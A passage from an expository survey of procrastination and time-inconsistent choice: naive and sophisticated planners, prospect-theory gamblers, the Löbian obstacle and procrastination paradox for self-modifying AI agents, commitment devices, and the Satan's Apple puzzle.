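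Asheim found this jump unsatisfactory and proposed a different kind of partial naivety. His agent knows what his new preferences would be if they changed, but assigns probability p to his present preferences lasting until the next period. If they lasted, he would carry out his present plan and do the task. In the example, he is indifferent between acting and waiting when he thinks the task has a 1/2 chance overall of getting done next period. The larger p is, the less of that chance has to come from his acting under changed preferences. His probability of acting in each period falls from 1/2 when p is 0 to 1/3 when p is 1/4, and to zero when p reaches 1/2. If he does act with these probabilities, raising p from 0 to 1/4 doubles his average delay from one period to two.

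On Asheim's account, a little naivety causes a little more delay, and only a lot of it causes endless delay. The account also explains why the agent isn't surprised when he fails to follow his plan, since he can blame bad luck. But bad luck becomes a less plausible explanation as the delays add up. An agent with p at 1/2 who has put the task off ten times has seen an event he thought had about a one in a thousand chance of happening, and he still doesn't revise p. Asheim calls the belief extreme but not irrational, because a person who is completely certain of a probability can't learn from a run of bad luck.

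### How much naive planning can cost

To compare all possible tasks, Kleinberg and Oren drew each one as a graph. The points are stages of progress, and the arrows are steps from one stage to another, each with a cost. At every point, a naive agent looks for the route to the goal with the lowest total cost, counting the next step's cost in full and multiplying the costs of all later steps by β. He takes one step and then recalculates the route.

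In their first example, β is 1/2 and the agent can take three routes, with step costs of 16, 2 and 2; 8, 8 and 8; and 8, 2 and 16. The first route has the lowest total cost, 20, but the agent sees the totals as 18, 16 and 17, so he starts on the second. The second and third routes share their first step. After taking it, he sees the remaining cost as 8 + 4 = 12 on the second route and 2 + 8 = 10 on the third, so he switches to the third, and his total cost is 26.

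The graph of the parcel problem is a row of days, with an arrow from each day to the next and another from each day straight to the goal. Because of its shape, Kleinberg and Oren call it a fan. (In this version the agent also feels today's cost of delay b times over, so he waits if (b − 1)c is greater than bx. With the numbers above that is 5 against 1.5.)

Postponement can do far more harm than it does in Akerlof's own parcel example. Suppose waiting carries no other penalty, but the effort of sending the parcel grows by 40 per cent a day. With b at 1.5, an effort of 10 today feels like 15, while sending the parcel tomorrow would take an effort of 14. He therefore waits, and he has the same reason to wait every day after that. After thirty days, the effort is about 24,000 times what it was at the start.

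Kleinberg and Oren proved that losses can grow exponentially with the number of stages only in a graph that contains a large fan once one merges some stages and ignores others. Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014), in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*, found the exact limit. If a graph contains no fan with k days in its row, a naive agent's total cost is at most b^(k−2) times the minimum, or about 3.4 times for b = 1.5 and k = 5. Large losses therefore require many successive chances to postpone, each with its own way of finishing the job.

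The same model covers people who give up halfway. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student on a three-week course who must complete two projects. A week with no project costs her 1, a week with one costs 4 and a week with both costs 9. Finishing the course is worth 16, and her β is 1/2. She does nothing in the first week. In the second, doing one project now and one next week feels like a cost of 6, while leaving both until next week feels like 5.5, so she waits. In the third week the two projects cost 9 and the reward feels like only 8, so she drops the course. If the teacher demands the first project by the end of week 2, she does one in each of the last two weeks and passes.

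Removing options can help this student a great deal, although it can never help an agent whose preferences are consistent. But Tang and colleagues proved that finding a set of options to remove so that the agent reaches the goal is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every large task.

### Gamblers who never stop

Preferences can shift in this way without any bias towards the present. In cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more strongly than gains, and give too much weight to small probabilities. With one of Hu and Zhou's settings, a 1 per cent chance of a gain gets a weight of about 8 per cent.

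Suppose a gambler with these preferences can make fair bets of £1 for as long as he likes. He plans to stop as soon as he is £1 down or £99 up. His chance of winning the £99 is 1 in 100, but because he overweights it, the plan is worth about 4 to him, while not playing is worth 0. If he loses the first bet, stopping is worth −1.5. A new plan, to stop when he has lost one more pound or won £99 from here, is worth about 2.8, even if he still measures gains and losses from the money he came with. So he plays on. He accepted the risk of losing £1 because the first plan as a whole was attractive, but once he has lost it, he can choose a new plan with the same small chance of winning £99.

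Barberis (2009), in *A Model of Casino Gambling*, showed that a gambler of this kind wants to switch strategies once he has started playing. Ebert and Strack (2015), in *Until the Bitter End*, proved that if a market offers a rich enough set of strategies, a naive investor with such preferences forever puts off stopping, because he can always find another gamble with a small chance of a large gain. They note that in a casino he may go on until he is bankrupt.

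They conclude that overweighting small probabilities and being naive about it together lead to unrealistic predictions, so the proof is better read as an objection to the model than as a description of real gamblers. The result also depends on what the gambler is allowed to do. According to *Randomized Strategies and Prospect Theory in a Dynamic Context* (2014), a naive gambler who can leave the decision to chance, for example by tossing a coin, may stop of his own accord. In Hu and Zhou's five-bet game, where very long shots aren't available, their naive gamblers mostly stop after winning and carry on after losing.

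### A horizon that moves with the agent

An agent can also wait forever because it looks only a fixed distance ahead. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, consider an artificial agent that can collect a reward of n/(n+1) at step n, the same payoffs as the account in the first section. The agent counts only rewards at the current step and the next one. The next reward is always a little larger than the current one, so the agent keeps waiting and never collects anything.

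The patient owner of the account did the same, but she had no best plan, whereas this agent has one at every step, which is to collect the reward at the next step. It abandons the plan because its horizon has moved on and now includes a better reward. If it cared only about what happened up to step 30, it would wait until step 30 and collect 30/31. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives its agents a fixed lifetime of this kind to keep their plans consistent. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9 would collect at step 3.

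Programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead also have a moving horizon. Lattimore and Hutter say that serious trouble of this kind seems rare in practice, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly better reward one move later.

Strotz's test for consistent plans is whether the weights of all the remaining dates change in the same proportion. Lattimore and Hutter also show that this test still works if the weights depend on the agent's age as well as on how far away a reward is. An agent with a fixed lifetime passes it without discounting at a constant rate. They also prove that what an agent loses by its own original standard can't exceed the sum of the changes in its weights. A rounding error therefore does little harm, but many small changes can add up.

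Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, report endless postponement in a simulation. Their agent could take a reward of 4 at any step, or go without for five steps and collect 1,000 on the sixth. With one setting of hyperbolic discounting, at each of 200 steps it planned to take the small reward once more and then start on the large one. It never started, and earned 792 instead of 33,000. This behaviour fits endless postponement, but the reported setting doesn't seem to produce it. By the paper's formula, this agent should value starting at once at about 100 and taking the small reward first at about 89, so the simulation may have used other numbers.

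If Lattimore and Hutter's short-sighted agent predicted its own behaviour, it could consistently behave in two ways. It could be disposed to collect at every odd step, and so get 1/2 at step 1, or at every even step, and so wait and get 2/3 at step 2. The parcel without a deadline is similar. It has five possible schedules of sending days, all equally consistent, and there is no last day from which to work backwards.

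This allows even a sophisticated agent to wait forever. Sarver describes one who is willing to wait one period but not two, and who could therefore plan to act in every odd period or in every even one. If in each period she expects to follow the schedule on which she acts in the next period, she always waits. She could have kept to either schedule, but she keeps changing which one she expects to follow. O'Donoghue and Rabin rule this out by requiring that an agent's beliefs about what she will do in a given period stay the same as time passes.

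## Leaving the task to a later self one trusts

An agent can postpone a task forever even when delay brings no gain, because it trusts its later selves to do the job. The owner of the EverBetter wine, by contrast, waits because the wine improves, and Akerlof kept his parcel because sending it today felt worse than sending it tomorrow would. The standard example of postponement through trust comes from research on artificial agents that can rewrite their own programs. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call it the procrastination paradox, after people who always plan to do a piece of work later.

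### The button

An agent wants somebody to press a button and does not care when. At each of infinitely many time steps, a new copy of the agent chooses whether to press it. The outcome is worth 1 to every copy if any of them ever presses the button, and 0 otherwise. Each copy presses the button unless it can prove that a later copy will, which seems like a sensible rule.

At step 1, the agent considers leaving the button alone and reasons as follows:

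1. The agent at step 2 follows the same rule, so it will either press the button or leave it.
2. If it presses, the job is done.
3. If it leaves the button, it must have proved that some agent after it will press.
4. Its proofs are trustworthy, so some agent after it really will press.
5. Either way, somebody presses after step 1.

The agent has now proved that a later agent will press the button, so under its rule it does not press. But the agent at step 2 can reason the same way about step 3, and so can every agent after that. As a result, nobody ever presses the button, although every agent has proved that a later agent will.

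There was no best year to drink the wine, but here pressing the button at any step is a best plan. The agents' preferences also never change. Their only mistake is a false belief about their successors, which they form at point 4. Akerlof's naive agent also had a false belief about what he would do tomorrow, but he formed it by ignoring his own bias, whereas these agents know exactly which rule their successors follow.

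A deadline would make the reasoning harmless. If step 30 were the last, the agent there could not prove that a later one would press, so it would press, and all the earlier agents would be right to rely on it. Without a last step, each agent relies on the next, and none of them ever presses.

### Why an agent cannot prove its own proofs sound

Fallenstein and Soares wanted an agent that could safely approve changes to itself. Their agent has a default action and a clever component that it does not fully trust. The component can suggest a different action, but it must supply a formal proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof before acting on the suggestion. In the button case, pressing the button is the default and leaving it unpressed is the suggestion.

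Now suppose the suggestion is to build a successor of the same design. The successor will take either its default action or one it has proved to be at least as good, so it will do at least as well as its default if what it proves is true. If the successor is much more intelligent than the agent, the agent can't avoid relying on those proofs by working out the successor's every move in advance. Fallenstein and Soares address this case in *Vingean Reflection*.

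A formal theory is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers, can also express claims about proofs, because one can code statements and proofs as numbers. A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. To trust a successor that uses a theory S, the agent needs the following principle for every statement A:

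if S proves A, then A

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, shows what happens without this trust. A machine builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the machine's own theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine knows that A is provable but can't conclude that A is true. It has to go through the whole proof line by line, even though it already knows that every line will be correct.

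The machine cannot prove the principle for its own theory S if S is consistent. If A is "0 = 1", the principle becomes "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, this amounts to the claim that S does not prove 0 = 1, which means that S is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory can prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program could list its axioms.

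Löb's theorem (1955) sets a stricter limit, which is that S can prove "if S proves A, then A" only when S already proves A. So if an agent's theory contained this principle for "somebody will press the button", it would prove that somebody will press the button, whatever the agents actually did.

An agent that uses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, lacks the principle and so can't approve a successor that also uses ZFC, even when the change is obviously safe. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. But the same agent can't approve leaving the button to a later self either, so it presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares therefore warn that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the procrastination back.

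One could let the machine act on A whenever it has proved that A is provable. Weaver points out that this handles the assistant's report, but not a case where the machine has proved only that A is either true or provable. The agents with the button are in much the same position, since each knows only that the next one will either press it or have a proof.

### Infinite chains of trust

Gödel's theorem allows a theory to prove that a different theory is sound, so each successor could use a different theory. The simplest scheme, which Fallenstein and Soares describe, starts with ZFC and repeatedly adds axioms stating that the theory so far is sound. An agent that uses the seventh extension can approve a successor that uses the sixth, and so on down to ZFC. The agent can put off pressing the button at most seven times in this way, but this also limits it to rewriting itself seven times.

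To allow unlimited rewriting, one would want an infinite sequence of theories T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, each proving that the next is sound. For instance, Tₙ could be Peano arithmetic plus the principle "if Tₙ₊₁ proves A, then A" for every A. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reports a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits this definition, even though it looks circular because each theory is defined in terms of the next.

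Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that if every theory in such a chain extends Peano arithmetic and proves the soundness of the next, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A model of a theory is a structure in which its axioms are true. The standard model of arithmetic contains just 0, 1, 2 and so on, while a nonstandard model also contains "numbers" larger than all of these. So none of the theories is true of the ordinary numbers, which means they are all unsound.

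Yudkowsky wrote up the result after a workshop in December 2013 and called it the Procrastination Theorem. The button example shows why it holds. The agent at step n uses the theory Tₙ and leaves the button unpressed exactly when Tₙ proves that a later agent will press it. T₁ proves that the agent at step 2 will either press the button or have a proof in T₂ that a later agent will. T₁ also proves that T₂ is sound, so it proves that some agent after step 1 will press. The same argument works for every theory in the chain, so nobody presses the button and every theory has proved something false.

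The theories can be consistent and still prove something false, as in a chain that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already constructed. In the button case, T₁ proves that some agent presses the button at some step. But it also proves that the agent at step 1 does not press, and likewise for steps 2, 3 and so on, because T₁ can check the proof each agent relied on. Both claims are true in a nonstandard model, where the press happens at an infinitely large step that is never reached in ordinary time.

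If all the agents' theories are sound, some agent is certain to press the button, because otherwise every agent would have relied on a false theorem. By the Procrastination Theorem, such a sequence must contain infinitely many theories that don't prove the next one sound. An endless sequence of agents therefore can't both be sure to press the button and keep fully trusting their successors' proofs.

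### How much trust is left

An agent may not need full trust. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, builds an infinite chain of theories that are all sound if ZFC is consistent. Tₙ is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent unless n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. For any particular n, Tₙ can check by calculation that n is not such a code, and so prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that no n is such a code, which keeps the construction consistent.

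An agent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can trust the successor with a goal such as "do not destroy the world". If the theory falsely proved that the world would never be destroyed, the destruction would happen at some definite step. The theory could confirm this by calculation, and so would contradict itself. But no such calculation refutes a false proof that somebody will press the button, because at every step the press might still come later. Knowing that the theory is consistent is therefore not enough for the agent to trust its successor to complete a task eventually.

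Fallenstein and Soares extend this result to agents with discounted goals. If the weights of all future steps add up to a finite number, whatever happens after some late enough step can hardly change the total. Any shortfall therefore shows up after finitely many steps, and an agent can justify an endless series of rewrites. Discounting removed the jump in the value of the wine for the same reason. However, the agent has to accept that losing everything after some late enough date would hardly matter, and somebody who wants civilisation to last indefinitely may not accept that.

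Using probabilities instead of proofs does not automatically help. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues falls into almost the same paradox. A related tool, the reflective oracle, is a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to give a certain output, even if the program itself consults the oracle. Let aₙ be the probability that the agent at step n presses, and bₙ the probability that it or a later agent does. Then

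bₙ = aₙ + (1 − aₙ)bₙ₊₁

An agent that maximises expected utility must press if bₙ₊₁ is below 1. If bₙ₊₁ is exactly 1, it can press or not, since it expects the best outcome either way.

Suppose some bₙ were below 1. By the equation, bₙ₊₁ can't be larger than bₙ, so it would be below 1 too. The agent at step n would then have to press, which would make bₙ equal to 1 after all. So every bₙ is 1. But this puts no limits on the aₙ, and if they are all 0, the equation just becomes 1 = 1. Everyone can be certain that somebody will press even though nobody does. The same thing happened with the wine, where V(t) = 7 solved the value recursion because each year's 7 came from the next year's. (The agents may also press, since the equations allow any values of aₙ. The oracle just fails to rule out the bad case.)

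### Whether the infinite case matters

In an online discussion of the reflective-oracle result, one commenter doubted that infinite buck-passing could happen in real life and thought it unreasonable to demand correct answers to infinite decision problems, since so many ways of reasoning fail on them. The commenter's best case for the paradox was that a person sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it immediately. In the commenter's view, a formal account of reasoning that misses this is incomplete, so one can't be confident in what it implies about machines. The reply argued instead that the paradox matters because people want AI systems to build successors that those systems can trust. An endless sequence of systems that each trust the next would achieve this, but the systems would also prove that one of them presses the button when none does.

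The doubt seems fair for the button. Any known last step removes the problem, so the paradox is weak evidence that a real machine would procrastinate. But the Löbian obstacle doesn't depend on infinity. Weaver's machine can't accept even one report from one assistant, and the infinite chain arises only from trying to remove the obstacle without fixing the number of successors in advance.

The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the logics of knowledge and belief behind most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs. It offers two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

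Weaver's remedy is to add the notion of an "assertible" statement, roughly one that has a perfect justification. His extended theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible, but it has no general principle that whatever is assertible is true. If the original theory is sound, the extended one never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible. Therefore, if agents left the button unpressed only after proving in this theory that "a later agent will press" is assertible, at least one would press it. The agents still could not infer that the statement is true from its being assertible, as the original argument for waiting requires.

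### Later work on trusting a successor

More recent work has moved away from proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) counts an agent as trusting its successor if the agent would not prefer to modify the successor, given the chance. The paper discusses Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. It also studies updateless agents, which choose what they would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

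Demski and his co-authors first prove that an agent which chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, if only its outward behaviour affects the outcome. They find this unsatisfying because it leaves later selves nothing to decide. An agent that chooses one action at a time has more need to trust its later selves, but it can get stuck. Suppose it gets $10 for pressing a green button twice, $5 for pressing a red one twice, and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red now. Demski and his co-authors can prove that such an agent won't want to modify itself if they assume it never gets stuck this way, but they call that assumption unjustifiable and look for better ones.

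Their definition of trust doesn't rule out procrastination. In the reflective-oracle case where nobody presses, every agent is certain that somebody will, so none has a reason to modify its successor, and by this definition they all trust each other.

The 2025 proofs also idealise the agent's reasoning by assuming that it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned working note, tries to replace this agent with one that learns from its mistakes. It claims that, under further conditions, the average advantage such an agent sees in modifying itself shrinks to zero over time. Demski's current project, according to MATS's *Abram Demski* page, models human intellectual progress and AI progress as two reasoners with limited computing power to study when one should trust the other.

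However, Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that self-modifying programs should have to supply a checkable proof with each modification, much as Fallenstein and Soares's agent does. She thinks progress in verification and in large language models makes the idea worth revisiting.

An agent can also trust its successors too little. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes Dean, who wants to get a lot of work done and would do better to go to bed early. He stays up late again because he doesn't believe an early night would make him work hard tomorrow. In the post's formal model, every later self predicts its successors correctly and makes its best move given that prediction, yet the agent as a whole does badly. Each self keeps to the bad pattern because it expects its successors to punish any departure from it. The post notes that this threat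 may not be credible, since the later selves might have no reason to carry it out once a departure has happened.

Distrust might even stop an artificial agent from building a successor. Salib (2026) observes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that standard accounts of AI catastrophe often assume that a system able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. According to Lawfare, which published the paper, he argues that such systems would hesitate because they would find it hard to align a successor, for the same reason that humans find it hard to align them.

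## Sophisticated choice: predicting what one will do later

Each agent with the button relied on a successor who did not act as hoped. A sophisticated chooser assumes that each of her later selves will do what it prefers when its turn comes. She predicts those choices by backward induction, pruning the decision tree from the last choice back to the one she has to make now.

### Pruning the tree

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) applies this procedure to someone who likes to stream a television show in her coffee break. Before the break, she most wants to watch one episode and get back to work. She would rather watch none than two, because after two she won't get her work done. But once she has seen the first episode, she will want to see a second. Later she will return to her original ranking and wish she had stopped at one.

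Her last choice comes after the first episode. She predicts that she will then go on to the second, so she rules out stopping after one. At the start of the break she prefers no episodes to two, so she watches none, whereas a naive viewer would have watched two. She has a boring coffee break, although she prefers watching one episode to none before, during and after the temptation.

With three choices in a row, a sophisticated chooser can do worse than a naive one by the standards of all her selves. Suppose a woman is considering a three-year piano course that she can stop after any year. At the start of the first and third years, her ranking from best to worst is two years, three years, no years, one year. At the start of the second year, it is three years, one year, two years, no years.

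If she reached the third year she would stop, since she would then prefer two years to three. So carrying on in the second year would mean doing two years in all, and at that point she would rather stop at one. Starting the course therefore means doing one year, which she ranks last, so she never starts. A naive woman with the same preferences starts out intending to do two years, carries on intending to do three, and then stops after two. In all three years she prefers doing two years to never having started. Lotito, in *Resolute Choice in interaction*, discusses a proof by Grout (1982) that preferences with this result exist for every decision tree with at least three choice points.

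### Why the wine owner can't predict herself

The economists Karni and Safra model a sophisticated chooser as a series of agents, one at each choice point, who play a game with one another. Lotito explains that the chooser's behaviour is then a subgame perfect equilibrium of that game, which means that the agent at every choice point, including those the game never reaches, makes the best choice given what the later agents would do. One can also think of an equilibrium as a consistent prediction, since every self who believes the prediction has reason to act as predicted.

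Backward induction finds a consistent prediction when there is a last choice. Some problems without a last choice have consistent predictions too. Akerlof's parcel, for example, has five consistent schedules when there is no deadline. The owner of the EverBetter wine also has no last choice, and she has no consistent prediction if the wine improves every year and drinking it in any year is better than never drinking it.

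To see why, suppose the owner had a consistent prediction, and list all the years in which she is predicted to drink the wine if she still has it.

1. If the list contains two or more years, take one that has another after it. By waiting in that year she would get to drink the wine in the next listed year, when it will be better. So she would wait, and the year does not belong on the list.
2. If the list contains one year or none, take any year that comes after everything on it. Nobody will drink the wine later, so she must drink it now or lose it. So she would drink it, and the year belongs on the list after all.

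Every possible list contradicts itself, because she should wait if some later self will drink the wine and drink it now if none will.

In games without an equilibrium of this simple kind, players can often reach one by choosing at random. Suppose, then, that the owner drinks the wine in each year with some probability, which may differ from year to year. Let u(t) again be the value of drinking it in year t, and let W(t) be the expected value of waiting in year t, given what she will do afterwards. In equilibrium, she gives a positive probability only to options that are best for her at the time. Whatever she does next year will therefore be worth as much as the better of her two options then:

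W(t) = max(u(t+1), W(t+1))

So W(t) is at least u(t+1), which is greater than u(t). Waiting is strictly better than drinking in every year, so she must drink with probability zero in every year. But then she never drinks the wine and W(t) is zero, which is less than u(t), so randomising leads to the same contradiction.

One random plan shows what goes wrong. Suppose the wine's quality in year t is 1 − (1/2)^t, and each year the owner tosses a coin and drinks the wine if it lands heads. At the outset this plan has an expected value of 2/3, and if she follows it she is certain to drink the wine eventually. But if the coin lands heads in year 1, drinking the wine is worth 1/2, while ignoring the coin this once and following the plan from next year on is worth 5/6. In any year t, ignoring heads once is worth 1 − (1/2)^t/3, which is always more than the wine is worth that year, so she would never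 drink it when the coin lands heads.

Randomising did help Asheim's agent, because a suitable chance of further delay made him indifferent between acting and waiting. The wine owner is never indifferent, because even the worst thing she can expect her self next year to do is better than drinking now.

Imagining later and later deadlines doesn't produce a consistent prediction either. With any deadline, she will wait until the last year to drink the wine, so as the deadline gets later, the prediction approaches one on which she always waits. But if she were always going to wait, she would do better to drink the wine today.

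So sophisticated choice gives the owner no advice, not even to wait forever. This counts less against the theory than it might seem, since its usual formulations exclude such cases. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* derives the requirement to maximise one's preferences only for cases where some outcome ranks highest. According to Lotito, Hammond's decision problems are bounded, and McClennen assumes that when an agent has finitely many plans, there is at least one she doesn't rank below the others.

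### McClennen's complaint

McClennen objects to sophisticated choice even where it yields a recommendation. His argument grew out of a dispute about expected utility, whose defenders had argued that anyone who departs from it will sometimes choose a plan that is worse than another however events turn out. In *Formalizing a pragmatic perspective* (1990), McClennen answers that agents who depart from it can avoid choosing such plans, although those who choose naively typically can't. He then argues that sophisticated choosers can also end up choosing them.

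Hey and Lotito's agent has a 25 per cent chance of reaching a choice between a certain £30 and an 80 per cent chance of £50. At the start she wants to gamble on the £50, but she foresees that if she reaches the choice she will take the £30. An entrepreneur offers to make sure that she gambles, for £1 paid in advance. She accepts if £1 is too little to put her off gambling.

| What happens | Probability | She gambles on her own | She pays to be made to gamble |
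|---|---|---|---|
| She never reaches the choice | 75% | £0 | −£1 |
| She gambles and loses | 5% | £0 | −£1 |
| She gambles and wins | 20% | £50 | £49 |

She is £1 worse off in every row than if she had gambled without help. In McClennen's terms, she could have acted as her own agent without paying anyone.

*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* reaches the same result without an entrepreneur. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, because they know the chance of red is one third. Suppose that, before a coin toss and a draw from the urn, such a person can take a bet that pays $1 for certain, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. The chance of winning the $100 is exactly one third, whatever the mix of black and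 yellow.

Alternatively, he can wait for the coin to land and then choose either a bet that pays $100 on red, or $2 for certain plus a bet that pays $100 on black after heads and on yellow after tails. He foresees that he will bet on red either way, because he dislikes unknown odds and $2 isn't enough to make up for them. Waiting would therefore give him a one in three chance of $100, so he takes the initial bet instead of waiting, because it has the same chance and an extra $1. But if he had waited and then bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, he would have won the $100 in the same cases as with the initial bet and always had $1 more.

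The television viewer faces no uncertainty, so we can't say that watching one episode is better than watching none however events turn out, but she does prefer it at every point. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* interprets skipping the first episode as a sacrifice she makes to stop herself watching the second. If she had been able to resist the second episode, she could have avoided it without giving up the first.

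### Whether the better plan was feasible

Defenders of sophisticated choice, whose reply McClennen sets out in *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), say that she could not have carried out the better plan. At any later point, they argue, an agent will choose as she would if she faced that choice for the first time. She can make a resolution but can't carry it out, and if she relies on one she will behave like a naive chooser. A plan she would abandon halfway is not one of her options, so she can't be faulted for passing it up, even if it would have been better. On this view Hey and Lotito's agent spends her £1 well, because her real alternative was a 25 per cent chance of £30.

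The strength of this reply depends on why she can't carry out the plan. Hammond's addict may be unable to stop once he is addicted. If so, he is right to leave "take the drug and stop" out of his calculations. But nothing prevents Hey and Lotito's agent from gambling, and she has no craving for the £30. The prediction that she will take it depends on assuming that she always does what she prefers at the time.

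If that assumption is a claim about psychology, it could be true of some people and false of others. If it is a claim about rationality, McClennen disputes it. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* has the viewer predict what she will *rationally* do, and calls it "rationally impossible" for her to watch one episode and stop. McClennen's opponents therefore need an independent argument for always following present preference. McClennen needs to explain why an agent would act against it, which his theory of resolute choice is meant to do.

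### Buying commitment

Sophisticated people do buy services like the entrepreneur's. Schelling (1980) gives the example of Christmas savings accounts, which commit customers to weekly deposits until a date in November. Some of these accounts pay less interest than ordinary ones, and the difference is in effect a fee for making people save.

In an example from Collins's *Commitment*, an agent with a β of one half can start spending at once, which is worth 10 to her in each of three periods. If she saves in the first period and spends in the second, she gets 20 in the second and 10 in the third. Suppose that saving until the third period would bring her 45. At the start, she values these three plans at 20, 15 and 22.5, so she would like to save until the third period. But in the second period she will value spending at 25 and saving at only 22.5, so she will spend. Since she foresees this,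 she is really choosing between the plans worth 20 and 15, and she starts spending at once.

Collins then introduces lay-by, in which a customer pays a deposit and an administrative fee towards something she will receive later. If lay-by could hold this agent to saving until the third period, she would pay a fee of up to 2.5 at the start. A naive agent with the same preferences would pay nothing, because he already expects to save.

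The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a workplace scheme that puts part of a person's pay into a retirement fund. She can't withdraw the money without a large penalty, and she has to give a month's notice to leave the scheme. The hyperbolic discounter who chose between $100 and $110 a day later can illustrate how these two conditions differ. On the day she can take the $100, she values the $110 at only $55, so a penalty of more than $45 for taking the $100 would make her wait, and she would never have to pay it. A notice period instead makes her decide early. She prefers the $110 whenever the $100 is more than nine days away, so any notice period longer than that would be enough. A person who hates breaking promises could get a similar effect by promising a friend that she will save.

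Odysseus took a stronger measure. He wanted to hear the Sirens sing but feared that their song would lure him into danger, so he had his companions tie him to the mast and told them to resist his attempts to get free. He then could not abandon his plan, whereas a penalty only makes abandoning a plan less attractive. Similarly, the viewer could safely watch the first episode if her television switched itself off afterward.

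A sophisticated chooser can also protect a plan by avoiding information. Hey and Lotito's agent will gamble only if she has to decide before she learns whether she will reach the choice. So at the start she would rather not find out until she has decided, and she might pay to avoid finding out sooner. Lotito notes that Karni and Safra regard this aversion to information as a way of committing oneself. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* counts paying to avoid information as another case of choosing a dominated plan, since the agent could have accepted the information and acted as if she didn't have it.

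Laibson (2015) models a present-biased agent with a task to do, and includes the time, effort and money that setting up a commitment can take. The agent learns how much effort the task will take only at the start of each period, which is a further disadvantage of committing early. Suppose that sending Akerlof's parcel takes an effort of 2 on a quiet day and 18 on a busy one, that the two are equally likely, and that he still loses 1 for each day of delay. If he signs a contract to send it tomorrow, his effort will average 10. If he stays free and sends it on the first quiet day from tomorrow on, he bears an effort of 2 and, on average, one extra day of delay, or 3 in total. He is therefore better off without the contract, provided he follows the plan. He would follow it despite his bias, because with b at 1.5, sending the parcel on a quiet day feels like 3 and waiting feels like 4.

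Whether a penalty can stop the wine owner from waiting depends on how much better the wine can still get. If its quality in year t is 1 − (1/2)^t, a penalty of 0.001 for not drinking it in year 10 is enough. The wine is worth about 0.99902 that year, and if she waits, she ends up with less than 0.999 after the penalty. So she can be sure that she will drink it in year 10, even though she has no consistent prediction of what she would do if she didn't. But if the wine gains one unit every year, no fixed penalty is large enough. She could lose 100 units for missing year 10, drink the wine in year 111 and still be better off. To be sure of drinking it by a certain date, she would have to give up the ability to wait any longer, as Odysseus gave up the ability to steer towards the Sirens, and she would still have to choose the date.

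## Satan's Apple and the power to bind oneself

The owner of the wine could not form a consistent prediction of her own behaviour. In Satan's Apple, a puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, Eve can predict exactly what she will do, but the prediction doesn't help her. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Eve may take whichever she likes. She has to leave the Garden of Eden only if she takes infinitely many. Either way, she eats what she takes. She cares most about staying in the Garden and, after that, about eating as much apple as possible.

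Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns numerical values to Eve's outcomes. Piece 1 is half the apple, piece 2 a quarter, piece 3 an eighth and so on, and each piece is worth its size to her. Having to leave the Garden is worth −10. Taking nothing is therefore worth 0, taking the first ten pieces about 0.999, and taking every piece 1 − 10 = −9.

Satan advises Eve to think about one piece at a time, starting with piece 1. Let x be the value of whatever other pieces she takes.

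| Other pieces Eve takes | She takes piece 1 | She refuses piece 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | x + 1/2 | x |
| Infinitely many | x + 1/2 − 10 | x − 10 |

Eve does better by half a unit in both rows if she takes piece 1, so taking it dominates refusing it. The same argument works for every other piece, so she takes them all and loses the Garden.

### Choosing all the pieces at once

Suppose first that Eve must choose all her pieces in a single decision. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that Satan's advice is then a mistake, though one that would be harmless in ordinary life. They imagine a man choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe. His green trousers go better than any other pair with whatever else he might wear. Since he has finitely many outfits, at least one is best. An outfit without the green trousers can't be best, because swapping them in would improve it. So he should wear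 them.

That proof works only if there is a best outfit, and Eve has no best set of pieces. She can improve any finite set by adding a piece, and any infinite set is worse than taking nothing. The only set she can't improve by adding a piece is the whole apple, which is one of those infinite sets.

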